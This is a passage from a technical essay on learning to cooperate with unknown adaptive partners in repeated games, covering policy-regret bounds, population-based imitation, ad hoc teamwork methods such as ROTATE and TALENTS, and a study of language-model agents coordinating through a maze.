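$$1-\gamma^{L+1}\ \le\ \frac{\varphi_t(b\mid h',h)}{\varphi_t(b\mid h'',h)}\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{L+1}}$$

for some γ below 1. The more recent rounds two histories share, the closer Bob's behavior after one must be to his behavior after the other.

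This restriction is much stronger than it first appears, because it applies even when L is 0 and the histories share nothing. Bob's probability of cooperating after one history must then be at least 1 − γ times his probability after any other. Tit-for-tat violates this for every γ, because his probability of cooperating drops from 1 to 0 when Alice defects. One of the three algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. Under that limit, the most responsive version of tit-for-tat cooperates about 53% of the time after Alice cooperates and about 47% after she defects.

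A strategy used now affects which histories occur later, so the expected payoff depends on products of probabilities from many rounds. This makes the problem non-convex, so step-by-step improvement can stop at a strategy that isn't the best one. The algorithms deal with this difficulty in different ways.

- The first algorithm assumes access to an oracle that solves non-convex problems. With it, the conditions on the comparator and fading memory for both Bob and the comparator are sufficient. But no efficient way of building the oracle may exist.
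- The second replaces the regret with a local version, which measures what Alice would have gained by changing her strategy in one round at a time. Ordinary gradient descent can keep this low, and this is the method that requires γ ≤ 1/8. Its guarantee covers only the local regret.
- The third treats the last M rounds as the state of the game and optimizes how often each combination of state and actions occurs, which makes the payoff linear. It keeps the original regret low, but Bob's strategy must change slowly. The number of states is 64 for M = 3 in a game with two actions each, and over a million for M = 10.

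The third algorithm is the most promising for partners like tit-for-tat. It lets Bob respond sharply to the last M rounds, as long as he plays at random a small fraction of the time. The random moves eventually end grudges. If Bob repeats his last action except in 1% of rounds, when he picks at random between two actions, he switches actions every 200 rounds on average.

However, the second and third algorithms give Alice information that she doesn't have in Loftin and Oliehoek's model. After each round, they update using Bob's strategy for that round, including what he would have done after histories that didn't occur. In Loftin and Oliehoek's model, Alice sees only Bob's actions, and much of her difficulty comes from not knowing how he would have responded if she had acted differently.

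Liu and colleagues tested the second algorithm on the Stag Hunt. Two players who both hunt stag get 1 each, and two who both hunt hare get 0.5 each. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. Stag is the better choice in a single round only if the other player chooses it with probability above 2/3, so cautious players can easily get stuck on hare. Both players ran the algorithm for 100,000 iterations with a learning rate of 0.01, starting from random strategies. Liu and colleagues averaged the payoffs over 10,000 runs and tried memories of one, two and three rounds. They report that minimizing local regret led the players to the stag equilibrium more often. The result is encouraging for two copies of one algorithm, but the experiment didn't test how Alice would do with a stranger who learns in another way.

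### What Bob is trying to do

The restrictions so far apply to Bob's behavior, whatever his reasons. But the forecasting Bob in the proof works out how long Alice will keep an action so that he can withhold cooperation for longer. One could object that he is a saboteur, and that we learn little about cooperation from a failure to cooperate with a saboteur.

Arora and colleagues argued in 2018 that it is more reasonable to expect an opponent who pursues his own payoff than one who wants to inflict regret. They proved that two players both achieve low policy regret if each uses a stable algorithm with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last m actions has little effect on it. Their version of policy regret also replaces only Alice's last m actions, and a stable Bob hardly reacts when those change. Both players can therefore have low policy regret and still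 do poorly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such players learn to defect and earn 0.2 each.

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest two ways of requiring Bob to adapt for a good reason. The first is computational rationality. Bob has a belief ρ about which strategy Alice is using, and a machine of size |φ| carries out his own strategy φ. His strategy is rational if, for every alternative φ′,

$$V(\rho,\varphi)>V(\rho,\varphi')\quad\text{or}\quad V(\rho,\varphi)=V(\rho,\varphi')\ \text{ and }\ |\varphi|\le|\varphi'|$$

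Here V is his expected long-run payoff, which he shares with Alice. In other words, Bob picks the simplest of his best replies, so he adapts only if he expects adapting to pay. (The published formula has ≥ in place of >, which would make the second condition redundant, but the text makes the intention clear.)

Left Bob, the grim trigger who never forgives Alice for playing Bottom, fails this test. If he is sure Alice will always play Top, he expects 2 a round, but always playing Left is simpler and earns the same. Suppose instead he thinks she is equally likely to play Top forever or Bottom forever. The grim trigger earns 2 a round in the first case and 1 in the second, an average of 1.5. A Bob who plays Left after Top and Middle after Bottom earns 2 in both. This Bob is more complex than one who never adapts, but the extra payoff justifies the added complexity.

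The weak point is that ρ can be any belief. Suppose Bob thinks Alice will choose her moves by coin toss until he has played Right a thousand times in a row, and then play Top forever. His best reply is to play Right a thousand times before switching to Left, no matter how ready the real Alice is to cooperate.

Loftin and Oliehoek's other proposal restricts these beliefs with a model from behavioral economics called a cognitive hierarchy. Level-0 players don't react to their partner. Level-1 players choose a best reply to some belief about level-0 players, and each higher level replies to the levels below it. We would limit Bob's level instead of his memory. Loftin and Oliehoek hope this would allow partners that adapt in complex ways while excluding pathological ones.

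A limit on levels doesn't by itself exclude the Bobs in their proof, at least if Bob's score is a long-run average like Alice's. If the forecasting Bob believes that Alice will play one of the ten actions in the coordination game for ever, he expects to earn an average of 1 a round, because he always starts matching her eventually and a finite wait doesn't affect the average. No strategy earns more, so he is a level-1 player. The switching Bob is also a level-1 player, because his strategy is a best reply to the belief that Alice always plays 7.

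The preference for simplicity would exclude both of them. If Bob believes Alice always plays 7, the simplest best reply is to play 7 himself. If he thinks she might repeat any one of the ten actions forever, he can copy her last action and earn 1 without forecasting anything. Giving Bob a reason to hurry would also help, since he would then lose something by waiting. The two proposals therefore look more useful together than apart, but Loftin and Oliehoek left the search for algorithms with guarantees under either to future work.

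Loftin and Oliehoek largely accept the objection about saboteurs. They conclude that new theories should account for the "intentions behind other agents' adaptive behavior", since a partner's willingness to forgive is not enough. Good intentions aren't enough either, as the partner who used fictitious play showed. He wanted exactly what Alice wanted and gave his best reply to everything he had seen her do, but he left her earning 1 instead of 2.

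## Learning from observed partners, and what the theorem means for ad hoc teamwork

If Alice can't rely on a stranger's patience or good intentions, she may still learn by watching how he treats others. Surgeons in the same hospital often work well with colleagues they have never met, because they share habits. In their 2023 paper on rationality, Loftin and colleagues defined such groups precisely so that they could ask whether an outsider could join one.

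They call a group socially intelligent if its members meet two conditions over a game of T rounds. Each member must be consistent, meaning that her average external regret is at most ε whoever her partner is. Any two members must also be compatible, meaning that when they play together, both come within ε of what they would earn in some efficient equilibrium. The 2023 definition requires this of only one of the two players, but later papers require it of both. Either condition may fail with a small probability δ. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other.

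Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. A pair that always chooses B is consistent, because neither player would gain by switching alone, but it isn't compatible. The definition of social intelligence can be easy to meet. A population of permanent defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets it, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round.

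Loftin and colleagues show that socially intelligent populations exist by constructing one. Every member follows the same convention and, as a safeguard, switches permanently to a standard algorithm with low external regret if its regret passes a threshold.

But knowing that Bob belongs to such a population is not enough for Alice to cooperate with him. The members of any socially intelligent population could share a secret code, an arbitrary sequence of opening moves, and fall back on some other consistent strategy as soon as a partner gets it wrong. They would still cooperate with one another because they all know the code. Alice doesn't know it, so she would probably face the fallback strategy, which could be any consistent strategy. To cooperate with every socially intelligent agent, she would therefore need to be able to cooperate with every consistent agent.

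A footnote adds that this is impossible in general and cites Loftin and Oliehoek's 2022 theorem. That citation needs a qualification, because the switching Bob from the proof isn't consistent if the players share their payoffs. When Alice settles on action 3, he keeps earning 0.1 a round, though always playing 3 would have earned him 1. With shared payoffs, any consistent Bob is as easy a partner as one who uses fictitious play, because if Alice keeps playing the row with the highest payoff, he has to come within ε of that payoff or his regret will be too high. If Bob's payoffs can differ from Alice's, both Bobs from the proof do count as consistent. For example, a Bob who always earns the same amount never has any regret, however he treats Alice.

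### Watching before playing

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, therefore let Alice see records of K games between members of the population before she plays T rounds with a member she hasn't met. Each player has a private type that determines their payoffs. The records include the players' types, but Alice doesn't know her own partner's type.

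In one of their examples, an experienced surgeon works with an inexperienced one, and each chooses a fast, balanced or cautious pace. Each gets a payoff of 7 if both are cautious and 6 if both choose the balanced pace. If both go fast, the experienced surgeon gets 4 and the inexperienced one gets 2. An experienced surgeon who mistakes a beginner for another expert will go too fast.

Alice's aim is to keep her altruistic regret low:

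$$R^{\text{alt}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(v_B-G_B(a_t,b_t)\Big)$$

Here $G_B$ is Bob's payoff and $v_B$ is his payoff in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for him. Alice's payoff doesn't appear, because she represents an assistant whose job is to help its partner.

Alice may learn nothing from records of players who are consistent but not compatible. Suppose Bob's payoff depends only on what Alice does. One type of Bob gets 4 when she plays A and 2 when she plays B, and the other type gets the reverse. Bob can't affect his own payoff, so he has no regret whatever he does, and his actions need not reveal his type. Even after watching infinitely many games, Alice can only guess. Half the time she guesses wrong, and Bob gets 2 a round instead of 4.

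Partners who are compatible but not consistent cause a different problem, because they may punish any mistake. In the game that Loftin and colleagues use to prove this, each player's payoff depends only on their own action. The first N − 1 actions give a payoff of 1, and the last gives 0. These partners begin with a k-step handshake. For the first k − 1 steps, each player issues a challenge by playing a random sequence of the actions that give 1. At step k, each must give the one correct response to the other's challenge. If Alice gets it wrong, Bob plays the action that gives 0 for the rest of the game. This lowers only his own payoff, but his loss counts as Alice's altruistic regret.

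Alice can copy the correct response if the challenge appears in her records. Otherwise she has to guess from N − 1 actions. Theorem 4.4 shows that, for some population of this kind,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^{\text{alt}}\big]\ \ge\ \frac{T-k}{e}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{(N-1)^{k-1}-1}{2K+1}\right\}$$

With N = 3 and an 11-step handshake, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible challenges. If they were equally likely, 10,000 records would almost certainly include every one. But the population can have one common challenge and 1,023 rare ones, each with probability 1/(2K+1). Each record contains two challenges, so each rare one is missing from all K records with probability about 1/e. When Alice meets a missing challenge, she guesses wrong half the time. Multiplying these figures gives the bound, which stops rising once the rare challenges have a combined probability of 1/2.

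The table shows the bound for each round after the handshake, with N = 3.

| Games watched | 11-step handshake | 21-step handshake |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 | 0.0094 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00009 | 0.092 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000009 | 0.0096 |

With the shorter handshake, the bound is still at its maximum after 1,000 games and falls to about a tenth of that after 10,000. Each extra step in the handshake doubles the number of games Alice needs.

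An earlier version of the paper, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), cited the 2022 theorem at this point to argue that banning grim triggers would not protect Alice, because other strategies can also leave her with regret close to 1/2. The published version drops the citation and gives a simpler reason. A forgiving partner can take arbitrarily long to forgive, so the T rounds may end first, leaving Alice no better off than if the partner had held a grudge.

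Compatible and consistent partners can still use a handshake, as long as it lasts for only about a fraction ε of the game. If T is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, it can last 11 steps. A member who sees Alice fail the handshake must then fall back on a consistent strategy, but that strategy need not reveal his type, so she may not know how to help him. Theorem 4.5 gives a lower bound for this case that also grows exponentially with the length of the handshake. The bound is largest when there are no records, and that case makes the secret-code argument precise.

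### Imitate, then commit

The obvious way to use the records is to imitate a member for the whole game. That takes an enormous amount of data, because the right move can depend on everything that has happened so far. Loftin and colleagues show that Alice can stop imitating once she and Bob are cooperating, and rely on his consistency after that. Their imitate-then-commit strategy has four steps:

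1. From the records, Alice works out how often members chose each action after each history of up to T̃ rounds.
2. She plays T̃ rounds with the same frequencies. After a history that isn't in the records, she picks an action at random.
3. She counts how often each pair of actions occurred in those rounds. She then draws one of Bob's actions, j, with probability equal to the share of rounds in which he played it.
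4. For the rest of the game, she plays each of her actions as often as she had played it in the rounds when Bob chose j.

Suppose Alice and Bob played Top and Left in six of the first ten rounds, giving Bob a payoff of 1 each time, and Bottom and Right in the other four, giving him 0.5. His average payoff was 0.8. Any other combination gives him nothing. Alice now picks one action to play in every later round, Top with probability 0.6 or Bottom with probability 0.4. Bob can reply to Top with Left and to Bottom with Right, so his expected payoff is still 0.8 per round. If Alice had instead chosen at random in every round with the same probabilities, Bob's best reply would have been Left, with an expected payoff of only 0.6.

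Alice has stopped reacting to Bob, so he can keep his external regret low only by finding a good reply. He doesn't need to know what she is doing, but he has a deadline for finding that reply, which the Bobs in the 2022 proof did not have.

Theorem 5.3 states the guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R^{\text{alt}}}{T}\right]\le \delta(K)+\varepsilon_1+\delta_1+\frac{T-\tilde T}{T}(\varepsilon_0+\delta_0),\qquad \delta(K)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,\tilde T\log K}{K}\right\}$$

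The term δ(K) covers imitation errors. The population is consistent over T rounds with error ε₀ and failure probability δ₀, and compatible over the first T̃ rounds with ε₁ and δ₁.

The formula appears to omit one source of loss. Suppose the game has two actions and gives both players a payoff of 1 when they match, and members alternate between the two actions. Bob earns 1 a round during the imitation phase, when any fixed action would have earned him half that. If Alice then commits to one action, he can refuse to match her for T̃/2 rounds and still have no external regret over the whole game. With T̃ = 100,000 and T = 1,000,000, this lowers his average payoff per round by 0.05, even if every term in the formula is close to zero. Adding a term of roughly T̃/T, which is small when the imitation phase is a small part of the game, would account for this loss.

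The amount of data needed grows exponentially with T̃, not with T. With two actions and an imitation phase of five rounds, about 3 million recorded games bring δ(K) down to 0.1. Six rounds require about 16 million. These figures don't depend on how long the game lasts. By the same formula, imitating a member for the whole of a 1,000-round game would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ recorded games.

But Alice can't make T̃ as short as she likes, because the population must already cooperate well during those rounds. If an 11-step handshake earns nothing and ε₁ is 0.1, the imitation phase must last at least 110 rounds. With three actions, the formula then requires more than 10¹⁰⁵ games. The result shows that Alice need not imitate Bob for the whole game, but its guarantee is practical only for populations that start cooperating almost at once.

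### Trained agents and their test partners

Researchers who train agents for ad hoc teamwork usually create a varied set of artificial partners, train an agent with them, and test it with others it hasn't met. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) note in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* that these partners typically follow simple hand-written rules or trained policies that no longer change.

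*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for generating teammates that expose the agent's weaknesses. The method alternates between training a new teammate and training the agent. It trains each new teammate to maximize the gap between what the best possible partner would achieve with that teammate and what the agent achieves now. It then trains the agent with teammates drawn at random from all those generated so far.

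A teammate that only maximizes this gap can learn to work well with its ideal partner but sabotage the game as soon as it recognizes anyone else. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward the teammate for acting so that some partner could still do well with it from the situations that arise in training, including those the agent causes. This resembles Loftin and Oliehoek's requirement that past mistakes not lower an action's value.

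They tested the idea in a five-round game where either player can end play early, which leaves both worse off. Teammates trained only to maximize the gap were almost certain to end play after more than a third of the 341 possible histories. Teammates trained with the extra reward had a close to zero probability of ending play after any history.

The main tests used a foraging task and five layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Each task had 9 to 13 test partners. ROTATE scored higher on average than all six rival methods on every task except a kitchen where each cook can prepare dishes alone. The test partners were competent and varied, but they chose their actions from the current state of the game and did not learn.

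*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents TALENTS, an agent that tries to recognize its partner's type during play. A neural network first learns to predict players' next moves from recorded games, and an algorithm clusters the playing styles the network finds. The agent then trains with artificial partners from each cluster. When it meets a new partner, it uses each cluster to predict the partner's next move and plays the response it learned for the cluster with the highest weight.

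A no-regret rule called fixed share updates the weights. It reduces a cluster's weight when the cluster predicts poorly, then redistributes a small share of the total weight equally. With four clusters and a share of 4%, no weight can fall below 1%, so a type the agent has ruled out can quickly regain weight. Without redistribution, old evidence accumulates, much like Bob's tally in fictitious play. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without redistribution failed to detect the change, and its score suffered in the second half.

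TALENTS had the highest average score with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners on three of four kitchen layouts, regardless of which of three populations supplied its training data. In the open kitchen, it scored 842 with data from the best population, against 574 and 470 for the two rival methods. One of those methods beat it on the fourth layout, where the cooks have strictly separate jobs. The artificial partners did not learn, and even when one was replaced halfway through, both the old and new partners followed fixed policies.

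The researchers also recruited 119 people. Each played three four-minute rounds, one with each type of agent, and teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than the others. Because people can learn, this is the better evidence about adaptive partners, although four minutes gives them little time to change their habits.

### How agents can do well without contradicting the theorem

Neither set of results conflicts with the theorem. The theorem's partner, Bob, depends on the algorithm he faces, whereas the researchers chose their test partners without tailoring them to the finished agent. An agent can do well on average with a dozen such partners and still fail almost completely with one built to exploit its habits. ROTATE searches for partners that exploit the agent during training, but it can find only those that its training methods can produce. Wang and colleagues point out that an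 agent with zero regret may not exist.

Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) prove in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that a formal guarantee can extend from training partners to strangers who behave almost like one of them. They train the agent against the mixture of partners that is worst for it. If every stranger is within distance ε of some training partner, the agent's worst total payoff over T rounds falls by at most εT²/2 times the largest payoff in a single round.

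They tested this on a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of up to 5 and 512 new partners within a distance (ε) of 0.5. The agent's worst total was 3.00 with both old and new partners, but the guarantee would have allowed a drop of 11.25, more than the whole total. In a game of 1,000 rounds with payoffs of up to 1, ε would have to be below 0.0002 to keep the possible loss under 0.1 a round. The guarantee is therefore not useful for the endless games in the theorem.

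TALENTS has a different kind of guarantee. Fixed share keeps the agent's prediction errors close to those of the best sequence of clusters, as long as the best cluster doesn't change too often. Its developers conclude that, with an unfamiliar type of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the most similar type it has seen. But the guarantee covers predictions, not rewards, and it doesn't account for how the agent's actions might change the partner's moves.

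Suppose the agent is paired with the switching Bob, and one of its clusters represents a partner who plays at random. Until the agent tries action 7 after Bob's deadline, that cluster predicts his moves as well as possible. The agent can therefore have low regret for its predictions and still earn 0.1 a round when action 7 would have earned it 1. Low external regret on the rewards would not help either, because no fixed action would have done better against the random moves that Bob actually made.

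### Language models as partners

Unlike Alice, agents built on language models can discuss what they are going to do. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 32 models used this advantage. Two agents had to find a path through a six-by-six maze. Each saw a map with about half the cells hidden, but the two maps together showed every cell. The agents had to agree on every move and were given no format for describing the maze.

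Almost all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone, even though the lone model also had to combine the two half-maps. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start and the goal had the same coordinates either way, so the mistake wasn't obvious.

When two different models were paired, their score often depended on which spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. The opening message often set the convention for the rest of the conversation, and o3 tended to copy its partner's vaguer style when it spoke second. In another experiment, o3 wrote only the opening message before a weaker model took over, which substantially raised the weaker pair's score. Bringing o3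 in later helped less.

The study is evidence that skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at doing it with an unfamiliar AI system. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The study also doesn't test the theorem, because the agents had a common goal and at most 50 turns, and nobody designed one to defeat the other. Their failures came largely from conventions they had not agreed on. That is closer to the handshake problem, except that these agents could have explained their conventions to each other.
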